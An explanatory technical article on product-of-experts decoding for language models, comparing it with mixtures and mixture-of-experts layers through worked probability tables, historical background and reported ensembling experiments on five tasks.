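# Product-of-experts decoding: combining constraints and preferences with a base language model

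## What does it mean to multiply language models together?

Product-of-experts decoding steers a language model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. It multiplies the probabilities from this base model by the scores of one or more other components, called experts, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. An expert can be a second language model, a classifier that recognises polite sentences, the grammar of a programming language, or a reward model trained on people's preferences. Text becomes likely only if the base model and all the experts score it reasonably well.

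### From next tokens to whole texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One special token marks the end of the text. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences, meaning those that close with the end token. The chain rule of probability connects the two descriptions:

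p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of the text "The meal was good" is the probability of opening with "The", times the probability of "meal" after "The", and so on, up to the probability that the text ends after "good". Rosenfeld (2000) points out in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* that the chain rule is exact. So a network that only predicts the next token still defines a probability for every complete text.

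The network's last layer outputs one real number per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant shared by all the candidate tokens. Decoding turns these probabilities into text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it, and running the network again. The pick is either the most likely token or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. Steering at decoding time means changing the logits or probabilities just before each pick.

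The usual measure of how far steering has moved a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

### The product, worked through

The product of experts is

p(x) = (1/Z) · f₁(x) · f₂(x) · … · fₙ(x)

where each fᵢ is an expert's score and Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of the unscaled product over every possible x. Here x may be a single next token or a complete text. The scores need not be probabilities; any non-negative numbers will do, provided that Z comes out finite and above zero. In steering, one of the factors is the base model itself.

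Suppose the text so far is "The meal was" and there are only three possible next words. The base model gives each word a number, and a politeness expert gives each word a second number.

| Next word | Base model | Politeness expert | Multiplied | Divided by Z = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The probability of "awful" drops from one in five to about one in twenty. "Good" stays on top even though the expert scores "fine" higher, because the base model favors "good" by a larger ratio than the expert favors "fine". Multiplying all the expert's scores by the same number changes nothing, so scores of 4, 5 and 1 would give the same last column.

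There is a physical way to picture this, which *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) offers as the intuition: a product gives the probability of drawing the same item from all the distributions at once. Draw a word from the base model and, independently, a word from the expert, and keep the result only if the two match. They match 37% of the time, which is Z, and 54% of the matches are "good". (A mixture, by contrast, picks one of the distributions at random and draws from that alone.)

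The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so programs usually multiply distributions by adding their logits and applying softmax once. In the example, "good" gets −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61, "fine" gets −1.20 − 0.69 = −1.90 and "awful" gets −1.61 − 2.30 = −3.91. Softmax turns these into 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. Logits can differ from log probabilities by a constant that is the same for every token, but softmax cancels it. All the experts must score the same list of tokens, so models with different vocabularies cannot be combined this way until one list is converted into the other.

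An exponent on an expert sets how much it counts. This exponent is the expert's strength, written α, and on the logarithmic scale it simply multiplies the expert's contribution:

p(x) ∝ base(x) · f(x)^α

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". In the politeness example different strengths give the following.

| Strength α | good | fine | awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model alone) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
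| 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

By strength 1, the expert has nearly eliminated "awful", which is most of its useful effect. Increasing the strength further mainly overrides the base model's ranking of the two acceptable words, and "fine" overtakes "good" at a strength of about 2.3. The KL divergence from the base model, with the steered distribution first, rises from 0.09 at strength 1 to 0.26 at strength 3. Reversing the order gives 0.13 at strength 1. A negative strength turns the expert into an anti-expert, making the words it scores highly less likely, and in this example "awful" becomes the most likely word.

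Experts and anti-experts often come in pairs. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) takes a base model P and two further models, q and p, and adds to the base model's logits α times the difference between the logits of q and p. A few lines of algebra turn this into

P(x) · [q(x) / p(x)]^α

up to rescaling, where x is the next token. The model q is an expert and p an anti-expert of equal strength. Where the two agree the ratio is one and the base model's preferences pass through untouched, so only the difference between q and p steers the text.

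### Opinion pools, Hinton and whole sentences

Statisticians multiplied probability distributions to combine people's forecasts well before anyone did so with neural networks. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys ways to merge several forecasters' distributions into one. One of them, the logarithmic opinion pool, raises each forecaster's probabilities to a weight, multiplies them and rescales the result. The weights usually sum to one, which makes the pool a weighted geometric mean. A product of experts is the case in which every weight equals one, as *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) notes.

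When the weights sum to one, the pool, or weighted product, is the distribution p closest to all the experts at once, in the sense that it minimizes the weighted sum of the divergences KL(p‖pᵢ). *Transductive Log Opinion Pool of Gaussian Process Experts* (2015) uses this result to justify the method without assuming that the experts are independent.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that whether the weights should sum to one or each equal one depends on what the experts know. If they all reason from the same information, the geometric mean is appropriate, so when every expert assigns a probability of 0.9, the group should too. If each has private evidence, plain multiplication is better, because several independent reasons for confidence should increase the group's confidence. Two experts at 0.9 on a yes-or-no question then give 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about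 0.99.

Language models fall between these cases. Two models trained on much the same text share most of what they encode about English, so multiplying them at full strength counts the shared part twice. Dietrich and List's reasoning suggests starting from the shared background distribution and multiplying in only what each expert adds to it, which is the expert's probability divided by the background's. This ratio is of the same kind as q/p above.

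The name comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose *Products of Experts* (1999) proposed building a model of complicated data out of many simple ones, each responsible for a single constraint. For sentences, one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) added a third, which makes size adjectives more probable before colour adjectives than after them. None of these experts could write a sentence by itself. Each puts most of its probability on nonsense, which is harmless as long as the nonsense differs from expert to expert.

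The 2002 paper describes one such specialist for text. The specialist gives most strings of English words the same low probability, but a higher one to strings in which "up" appears somewhere after "shut". Hinton's experts here are hidden Markov models, older sequence models that remember only their current state. A single one needs 2ⁿ states to carry n bits of information from the first part of a string to the rest. In a product, each small model has its own memory, so the number of bits carried grows in proportion to the number of models. Modern language models have far better memories, so this is a much weaker reason to multiply them. Dividing the work is still attractive because a narrow expert is easier to build than a model that does everything.

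Hinton also gave a reason to expect the combination to be good. When the weights sum to one, the geometric mean's KL divergence from the true distribution is never larger than the weighted average of the experts' divergences. The gap is log(1/Z), so combining experts helps only when they disagree, and it helps most when they disagree about things that never occur in the data. This guarantees only that the combination is at least as good as the average expert, not that it beats the best one.

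Such a model is easy to score with and hard to sample from. We can compare two texts by multiplying the probabilities the experts give each one, because Z is the same for both and cancels. Hinton's 1999 paper used unscaled scores to tell handwritten 2s from 3s. One product of 100 experts was trained on a thousand images of 2s and another on a thousand images of 3s, and their scores together classified 200 test images with two mistakes. The matching procedure described above is a valid way to sample, but two models generating whole pages independently would practically never produce the same page.

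In *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied*, Hinton and Teh (2001) list five desirable properties of a model of data. The first is that generating data from it should be easy, but they give this up because interpreting images or speech does not require generating any. Decoding consists of generating text, so the difficulty of generating from a product of models, which Hinton and Teh could accept, is the main technical problem here.

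Speech and language researchers had meanwhile reached the same formula by another road. Rosenfeld's complaint about the chain rule was that it had reduced language modelling to predicting single words, when agreement, coherence, length and whether a sentence parses at all are properties of the sentence. The model that Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001), in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, set out in full scores sentences directly:

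P(s) = (1/Z) · P₀(s) · exp(λ₁f₁(s) + λ₂f₂(s) + …)

P₀ is an ordinary language model, in those days an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it. Each fₖ measures some feature of the sentence, and each λₖ is its weight. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the formula multiplies a base model by experts, and it is an early example of doing so for whole sentences. If f is 1 for sentences that parse and 0 for the others, a weight of log 2 doubles the odds of a sentence that parses relative to one that does not. Older maximum-entropy language models also used exponentials of weighted features, but they predicted one word at a time, with a separate normalising constant for each preceding context. The idea did not come from Hinton's paper, since Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language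 models*, presented in March of that year, already refer to the model as one they had introduced earlier.

Any property that a program can compute can serve as a feature. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) looked for useful features by running a shallow parser on real sentences and on sentences generated from a trigram model, then counting how often each grammatical pattern appeared in each set. A pattern that is common in one set and rare in the other shows something the trigram model gets wrong.

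The approach did not catch on as a way to build better language models. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a 2001 survey by Joshua Goodman, gives two reasons: training was complicated and needed slow sampling methods, and the gain was small. A feature that provides one bit of information per sentence provides only a twentieth of a bit per word in a twenty-word sentence. The second reason matters much less for steering, because someone who needs a program that compiles, or a reply without insults, cares about that one property of the whole text and hardly at all about the average gain per word.

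### Why steer at decoding time

An alternative is to train the desired behaviour into the base model. This takes extra computation once, and generation then runs at its normal speed, but the result is a single fixed blend. Ten experts that a user can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, even without varying their strengths, and training a separate model for each would be impractical. A product covers all of these combinations with the same ten experts. A better politeness classifier can replace the old one as soon as it is ready, and changing an expert's strength means changing one number.

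*PoEM* (2026) shows how little the method needs when the experts are themselves language models. It combines existing trained models with a reference model through the rule

log p(next token) = log ref + α₁(log π₁ − log ref) + α₂(log π₂ − log ref) + …

up to a constant, where ref and each π stand for the probability that the reference model or a trained model gives the token. The decoder uses nothing but next-token logits, so the trained models can stay exactly as they are. With every α set to one, this is Dietrich and List's remedy for shared information: the common background counts once, and each trained model contributes only its departure from it.

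In this respect, decoding is closer to the old opinion pools than to Hinton's proposal, which was to train the experts together so that each would make up for the others' gaps. Off-the-shelf experts have not been trained together, and someone has to choose their strengths afterwards. Every expert that is a neural network must also process the text alongside the base model, so two experts of the base model's size roughly triple the computation per token. The rule above rescales at each token, whereas the target distribution in *PoEM* is a product over complete responses. The two generally differ, so the paper treats its decoder as an approximation.

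## How does a product of experts differ from a mixture of experts?

The term "mixture of experts" has two meanings, and neither is a product of experts. When statisticians contrast a mixture with a product, they mean a weighted average of the probability distributions that several models give. Developers who call a large language model a mixture of experts today mean a single neural network that contains many small sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token.

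### The weighted average

The average is the older meaning. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, presented a training procedure for systems of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. Hinton co-wrote that paper eight years before proposing products. In a mixture of this kind a further network, the gate, takes the input and assigns a weight to every expert. For an input x and a possible output y, the combined prediction is

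p(y | x) = g₁(x) · p₁(y | x) + g₂(x) · p₂(y | x) + …

The weights g are non-negative and sum to one, so the result is already a probability distribution and there is no Z to compute.

Training makes the experts specialise. The expert that predicts a case best gets most of the credit for it, so training adjusts it more than the others on similar cases, and a small early advantage grows into a speciality. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1991), Jordan and Jacobs arranged this competition among experts in levels. Their system splits its inputs into regions, splits those regions again, and learns a separate mapping for each. They developed the idea further in a 1994 paper on hierarchical mixtures.

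A product of experts divides the requirements among its experts, whereas a mixture divides the inputs, so each expert in a mixture must be able to do the whole job on the inputs it receives. Hinton's tense and number experts would be useless in a mixture, because whichever one the gate favoured would write sentences that were correct only in its own point of grammar.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

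Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers that carry information between token positions with feed-forward layers that process each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical case, and *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) gives the order of operations. In the larger gpt-oss model, each mixture-of-experts layer does the following at every token position.

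1. It takes the hidden vector, a list of 2,880 numbers that holds what the network has computed for this position so far, and brings it to a standard scale.
2. A router multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, which produces one score for each of 128 sub-networks.
3. The layer keeps the four sub-networks with the highest scores and skips the other 124.
4. A softmax over the four remaining scores turns them into weights that sum to one.
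5. Each of the four sub-networks processes the vector and returns another vector of 2,880 numbers.
6. The layer multiplies these four vectors by their weights, adds them up, and adds the sum to the original hidden vector.

In symbols, the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the selected sub-networks,

where h is the hidden vector and Eᵢ(h) the vector that sub-network i returns, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) writes it. The model has 36 layers. After the last one, the network computes its 201,000 or so logits and applies a single softmax over the vocabulary.

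Using only a few sub-networks for each token reduces computation. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and choosing four of 128 sub-networks still allows almost 10.7 million possible selections in each layer. Some other models are larger and activate a smaller share of their sub-networks. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to DeepSeek (2026). Each layer activates six of 384 routed sub-networks, plus a shared one that processes every token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 sub-networks, according to Kimi (2026). The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes selecting a few small sub-networks per token, often with a shared path, as the usual design for large models.

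The formula for y resembles the weighted average of 1991, but it combines hidden vectors, whose entries can be negative and have no fixed sum. The sub-networks don't produce next-token distributions that the layer could average or multiply. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed, unlearned function of the token's identity chooses the sub-networks, regardless of context. In Kimi K3, the router adds a correction to each sub-network's score when selecting the top 16, but leaves it out of the weights (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026).

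The last layer comes closest to a product. Logits depend linearly on the final hidden vector, apart from a common rescaling, so adding vectors there adds their contributions to the logits, which multiplies probabilities. But training never requires any of these contributions to be a sensible distribution by itself, and the output of every earlier layer goes through more nonlinear computation before reaching the logits.

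Products are useful for steering because every expert affects every choice, and the layer lacks this property too. In the equations of *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a sub-network that the router doesn't select contributes neither its output nor its score. If the router skips the one sub-network that would have helped, nothing else in the layer makes up for it. Routing also causes difficulties in training. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in its training loss to extreme values in these layers, which routing appeared to make worse. It reduced the jumps partly by using slightly older parameters to choose the sub-networks than it used for the rest of the computation. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that models of this type overfit more than ordinary ones when training repeats the same data.

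A model with such layers still outputs a single distribution over the next token. Product-of-experts decoding uses only each model's logits, so the base model, the expert, or both can have these layers.

### What averaging does to the politeness example

The table shows the equal-weight average and the product of the base model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the politeness expert (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) from the earlier example. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a stricter expert, which assigns "awful" zero probability and moves the freed probability to "fine".

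| Next word | Average | Product | Average, strict expert | Product, strict expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| fine | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| awful | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

If any expert gives a token zero probability, its probability in the product is also zero. In an average, the zero removes only that expert's share, so "awful" keeps half of the base model's 0.2. Changing the weights doesn't solve this. With a weight of 0.9 on the strict expert, "awful" still has a probability of 0.02, which reaches zero only when the strict expert has all the weight and the base model is ignored. This makes averaging nearly useless for enforcing a safety rule or a grammar.

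An average also can't give a word a higher probability than the highest one its members assign. The product gives "good" a probability of 0.54, which is higher than the members' probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4.

### One family of combination rules

The average and the product are two settings of a single formula. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine K language models through the generalised mean

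p(x) = (1/Z) · (w₁p₁(x)^τ + … + w_K p_K(x)^τ)^(1/τ)

where x is a complete text, the weights w sum to one, and the number τ (tau) selects the rule. The last column below gives the probability of "awful" in the original example, with equal weights.

| Rule | τ | Score before rescaling | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | towards −∞ | the lowest of the pₖ(x) | 0.125 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1 / Σ (wₖ / pₖ(x)) | 0.140 |
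| Product | towards 0 | p₁(x)^w₁ · p₂(x)^w₂ · … | 0.145 |
| Average | 1 | Σ wₖ pₖ(x) | 0.150 |
| Maximum | towards +∞ | the highest of the pₖ(x) | 0.167 |

The "product" in this family is the weighted geometric mean, which statisticians call the logarithmic opinion pool. It gives "awful" 0.145, barely less than the average does, while the plain product gives it 0.05. The plain product raises each factor to the power of one instead of one half, which amounts to squaring the geometric mean and rescaling. So most of the gap between averaging and multiplying in the politeness example comes from the total strength of the experts. At any strength, though, multiplication treats zeros differently from averaging. When τ is zero or below, a text gets zero probability if any model gives it zero, which corresponds loosely to a logical AND. When τ is above zero, a text keeps some probability as long as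 one model allows it, which corresponds loosely to a logical OR.

Each rule is also the best compromise under some measure of distance. The product minimises Σ wₖ KL(p‖pₖ), as the older work on opinion pools had found. The average minimises the same sum with the arguments swapped, Σ wₖ KL(pₖ‖p). The proofs are short. Write G for the rescaled geometric mean, with normalising constant Z, and M for the average. Then for any distribution p,

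Σ wₖ KL(p‖pₖ) = KL(p‖G) + log(1/Z)

Σ wₖ KL(pₖ‖p) = KL(M‖p) + Σ wₖ KL(pₖ‖M)

In each line, p appears only in the first term on the right, and that term is zero exactly when p equals G or M. The order of the arguments explains which texts get zero probability. KL(p‖pₖ) is infinite if p gives positive probability to a text that pₖ gives none, so the compromise can include only texts that every model includes. KL(pₖ‖p) is infinite if p gives no probability to a text that pₖ includes, so the compromise must include every text that at least one model includes. Chan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the other values of τ, using a family of divergences that includes both orders of KL as limits.

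DeepSeek's report describes a model that has mixture-of-experts layers but was trained with a product-type objective. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to minimise the weighted sum of KL divergences from itself to the specialists. If every specialist were scored on every prompt, a sufficiently flexible model would learn their weighted product. But DeepSeek wants the final model to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, and sorts the training samples by specialist. The result is probably closer to choosing an expert by subject than to multiplying the experts together.

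### Why an average cannot beat its best member

Suppose a program can check whether a text is correct, for example by running a database query. Let A(p) be the probability that a text drawn at random from p is correct, which is the sum of p(x) over all the correct texts. For a sequence-level average with fixed weights,

A(Σ wₖ pₖ) = Σ wₖ A(pₖ) ≤ the largest A(pₖ)

The equality holds because we can sum the probabilities over texts and models in either order. The inequality holds because a weighted average of numbers never exceeds the largest of them. More simply, we can draw from the average by picking one of the models at random and letting it write the whole text. The success rate is then the average of the models' success rates, which cannot exceed the best model's rate.

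The bound, which Chan and colleagues state for this purpose, applies only to one question at a time or to weights that stay the same for all questions. A gate that sends algebra questions to one model and history questions to another can beat both models over a whole exam, which is what the 1991 mixtures were designed to do. The bound also covers only random draws, not picking the single most probable answer. For example, two models might each answer the same question correctly 40% of the time but make different errors.

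| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Error A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Error B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Sampling from the average of the two models still gives the correct answer 40% of the time, although that answer is now the most probable one. The product always gives the correct answer because it is the only one both models allow. Unlike an average, a product can make a text more probable than either model does, since rescaling redistributes the probability of rejected texts among those that remain.

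Multiplying can just as easily go wrong. If two models are each right 60% of the time but word their correct answers differently, and they make the same mistake the rest of the time, their product puts all its probability on the mistake. With two models at equal weights, the accuracy of the geometric mean is C/(C + W), where C is the sum of √(p₁(x) · p₂(x)) over the correct texts and W is the same sum over the incorrect ones. Multiplying helps when the models overlap more on correct texts than on incorrect ones. It is more likely to help with short answers that have one correct form than with long answers that have many good phrasings.

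### Results on five tasks

Chan and colleagues tested these rules with three instruction-following models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, turning questions into SQL database queries, producing JSON (a structured data format) that fits a given schema, solving school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Each test used 100 randomly chosen problems and five repetitions.

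In the main experiment, the two "experts" were the same model given two different prompts. Similarly, one could multiply the probabilities a model gives to continuations of a prompt about a favourite physicist and a prompt about a favourite author. The experiment sampled from each combination using sequential Monte Carlo, which grows several weighted drafts in parallel, drops weak ones and copies strong ones. It used ten drafts and measured the weighted share that was correct. The scores below are percentages, in the order Llama / Qwen / Phi.

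| Task | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 / 13.6 / 26.2 | 43.2 / 16.0 / 29.0 | 41.2 / 15.8 / 28.5 | 37.5 / 9.6 / 27.3 |
| SQL | 36.9 / 54.5 / 36.4 | 42.4 / 56.4 / 35.8 | 41.9 / 56.2 / 35.7 | 39.3 / 52.4 / 33.6 |
| JSON | 86.1 / 95.9 / 87.8 | 89.7 / 95.6 / 88.3 | 88.9 / 95.5 / 87.1 | 86.9 / 95.5 / 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 / 84.8 / 15.4 | 76.5 / 79.1 / 28.4 | 78.1 / 77.2 / 33.1 | 73.4 / 75.0 / 3.9 |
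| MMLU | 58.3 / 73.3 / 77.2 | 57.2 / 72.8 / 75.2 | 54.5 / 72.8 / 75.3 | 49.7 / 71.9 / 74.2 |

The product beats the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the eight. Qwen loses more than seven points on GSM8K, and Phi gains nothing from the product on SQL or JSON, although the paper describes the gains as consistent apart from MMLU, where no rule helps any of the models. Averaged over all fifteen cases, the better prompt scores 57.1, the product 58.8 and the minimum 59.0. Much of that gain comes from Phi on GSM8K, whose score of 15.4% is implausibly low for a model of its size on school arithmetic and may reflect trouble with the answer format. Without that case, the product's advantage shrinks to half a point and the minimum's to about one point.

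Still, the better prompt is a demanding standard, since someone without an answer key would not know which of the two was better. The product beats the mean of the two prompts in fourteen of fifteen cases and ties it in the other. On GSM8K, Qwen's prompts scored 66.8 and 84.8, and the product scored 77.2, which is below the better prompt but above the mean. When experts differ greatly in quality, combining them can easily give worse results than using the better one alone.

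The minimum does best overall, scoring higher than the product in eleven cases and lower in three, usually by less than a point. It uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each text, so a high probability from one model can't make up for a low one from the other. The researchers found that the product helped mainly on problems where both prompts already succeeded some of the time. Qwen had fewer of these problems. Often one prompt succeeded and the other failed, or both did equally well or badly. Adding a third or later prompt to the minimum raised accuracy further for Llama and Phi but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and SQL.

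Chan and colleagues also combined pairs of different models under one prompt and reported similar gains. In that setting, they compared their rules with UniTE and GaC, two published methods that average next-token probabilities. Both methods scored below the mean accuracy of the models they combined. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat harsh on these methods, because the paired models differed greatly in accuracy and averaging was already known to do poorly in such cases.

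Better samples mostly went with higher accuracy for the minimum and the product, but for the average and the maximum the relation was weak and mostly negative. The measure of sample quality was the estimated logarithm of Z, which on average rises as the drafts get closer to the intended distribution. The bound explains the average's behaviour, since perfect sampling would put its accuracy exactly at the mean of its members. With ten drafts its accuracy was sometimes higher. Llama's average, for example, scored 39.3 on SQL, although its two prompts scored 36.8 and 36.9. The excess comes from the approximation and from chance, and the average approached the mean of the two prompts as the number of drafts grew.

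These experiments combine language models that can each write competently, on tasks with a right answer. They do not cover models trained for long reasoning, larger models or open-ended writing. They also do not include a narrow expert such as a politeness classifier, so they support multiplying more directly as a way to combine language models than as a way to steer one.

### The cost of drawing a text

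A mixture averages the models' probabilities for whole sequences. Sampling from it exactly takes little compute, because only one randomly chosen model has to run for each sample. Averaging the next-token probabilities at every step with fixed weights takes more compute, because all the models must run, and it gives a different distribution. To match the sequence-level average, the weights would have to shift as the text grew, towards the model that assigned a higher probability to the text so far.

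A product has no such shortcut, because every draw depends on all the experts. In tests by Chan and colleagues, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per problem on the JSON task. Combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts took 4.62 seconds. Running two prompts should about double the work, so part of the slowdown comes from the implementation. Combining models with different vocabularies required a byte-by-byte version, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

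| | Mixture of distributions | Mixture-of-experts layer | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover cases that different models handle well | Add parameters without using all of them per token | Find text that every expert accepts |
| Training | Jointly with a gate, or separately | Sub-networks and router together, inside one model | Often separately, with strengths chosen afterwards |
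| Routing | A gate or fixed weights choose among models | A router picks a few sub-networks per token and layer | None; every expert scores every candidate |
| Cost of a text | One model's run, if drawn exactly | A fraction of the model's parameters per token | All experts' runs, plus extra drafts for accurate sampling |
| Failure mode | Each member's bad texts remain possible | Wrong selection, unstable training, overfitting to repeated data | One mistaken zero removes good text; shared errors survive |

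## When does multiplying distributions act as a logical AND?

Multiplication is exactly a logical AND when every expert is a pass-or-fail test, which scores 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails. The product of the scores is then 1 if the text passes every test and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the base model gives

p(x) = base(x) / Z if x passes every test, and p(x) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the probability that a text from the base model passes all the tests. If one text in ten passes, each passing text becomes ten times as likely as before, and the passing texts keep their probabilities relative to one another. Drawing texts from the base model until one passes would give the same distribution. Of all the distributions that contain only passing texts, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, log(1/Z). Strengths make no difference here, because 1 and 0 stay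 the same when raised to any positive power.

With graded scores, the product is a soft AND, in which a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the base model gives two replies equal probability. The first scores 0.9 for politeness and 0.2 for brevity, and the second scores 0.4 for both. The products are 0.18 and 0.16, so the first reply is slightly more likely despite scoring half as much on brevity. A brevity score of zero would have ruled it out regardless of its politeness. Because high scores can offset low ones, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) says only that what is likely under a product is "typically" likely under all its factors. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a product of language models alone is always a soft AND, and a hard AND needs a rule that sets probabilities to zero.

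### Deriving the product from Bayes' rule

Multiplying graded scores is more than a convenient heuristic, because under one assumption it follows from probability theory. Let a and b be two attributes, such as "polite" and "short", and let p(x) be the base model. We want p(x | a, b), the distribution of the base model's texts that have both. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a, b | x)

If a and b are independent given the text, p(a, b | x) splits into two factors:

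p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) · p(b | x)

This is a base model multiplied by two classifiers. Bayes' rule also says that p(a | x) equals p(x | a)/p(x) times a constant, so we can write the same distribution using language models instead of classifiers:

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | a) / p(x)] · [p(x | b) / p(x)]

Dividing by p(x) makes the correction for a shared background that Dietrich and List's reasoning suggests. Multiplying p(x | a) by p(x | b) without this division counts the base model twice. For example, if two attributes have no bearing on the next word, the base model and both conditional models might all give three words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined distribution should be the same, but the direct product squares these probabilities, giving 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. With n attributes, the direct product counts the base model n times, which pushes the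 output further towards the base model's most common phrases as n grows.

*Naive Bayes-based Context Extension for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the corrected rule to inputs too long for a model. It splits the input into windows, gets a prediction from each, and uses the model's prediction without any context as p(x). According to the paper, the method's reliance on independence can limit its practical use. Windows from one document are often not independent, because neighbouring passages tend to repeat each other.

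The assumption that attributes are independent given the text is often harmless for complete texts. If a text settles whether it is polite and whether it is short, the two attributes are trivially independent given that text. The assumption can fail when the text is unfinished. Suppose half the completions of a draft email are both polite and formal, and the other half are neither. The chance of getting both attributes is 0.5, but the product of the separate chances is 0.25. If a second draft has a 0.6 chance of each attribute, independently, its product is 0.36. Multiplying therefore ranks the second draft higher, although it is less likely to end up with both attributes.

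Most measurements of this problem come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The attributes of a half-denoised image are still uncertain, like those of an unfinished text. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained such models on coloured handwritten digits. They requested combinations such as a cyan 4 either by giving the model both conditions at once or by giving it each condition separately and combining the results with the formula above. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier found both the right digit and colour.

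| Training images | Both conditions at once | Combined by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All combinations present, some rarer | 99.98 | 86.10 |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14 | 7.40 |

Digit and colour are unrelated, but the models learned to associate them because the training data was uneven. A language model could make the same mistake if, say, nearly all its polite training texts were also formal.

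### Where the analogy breaks down

In logic, "polite AND polite" means the same as "polite". Repeating a pass-or-fail test also changes nothing, but multiplying in a second copy of a graded expert sharpens the result. An expert that gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 puts 0.78 on the top word when multiplied by itself and renormalized, and ten copies put more than 0.99 on it. Hinton notes that raising an expert to the power of 100 is equivalent to using 100 copies of it. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same comments are also nearly copies, though this is harder to spot than an exact duplicate. Making the exponents sum to one, as in an opinion pool, removes the effect.

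Incompatible experts cause a different problem. Suppose one model writes enthusiastic film reviews and another writes hostile ones.

| Text | Enthusiastic | Hostile | Multiplied | Divided by Z = 0.0116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved it." | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| "I hated it." | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| "It is a film." | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.0098 | 0.84 |

The product mostly yields the bland sentence, which is neither model's top choice but has nonzero probability under both. If both models gave that sentence zero probability too, and each gave zero to the other's top choice, Z would be zero and the product distribution would not exist. A very small Z is therefore a sign that the models conflict, but the last column doesn't show this because rescaling makes it add up to one however small Z is.

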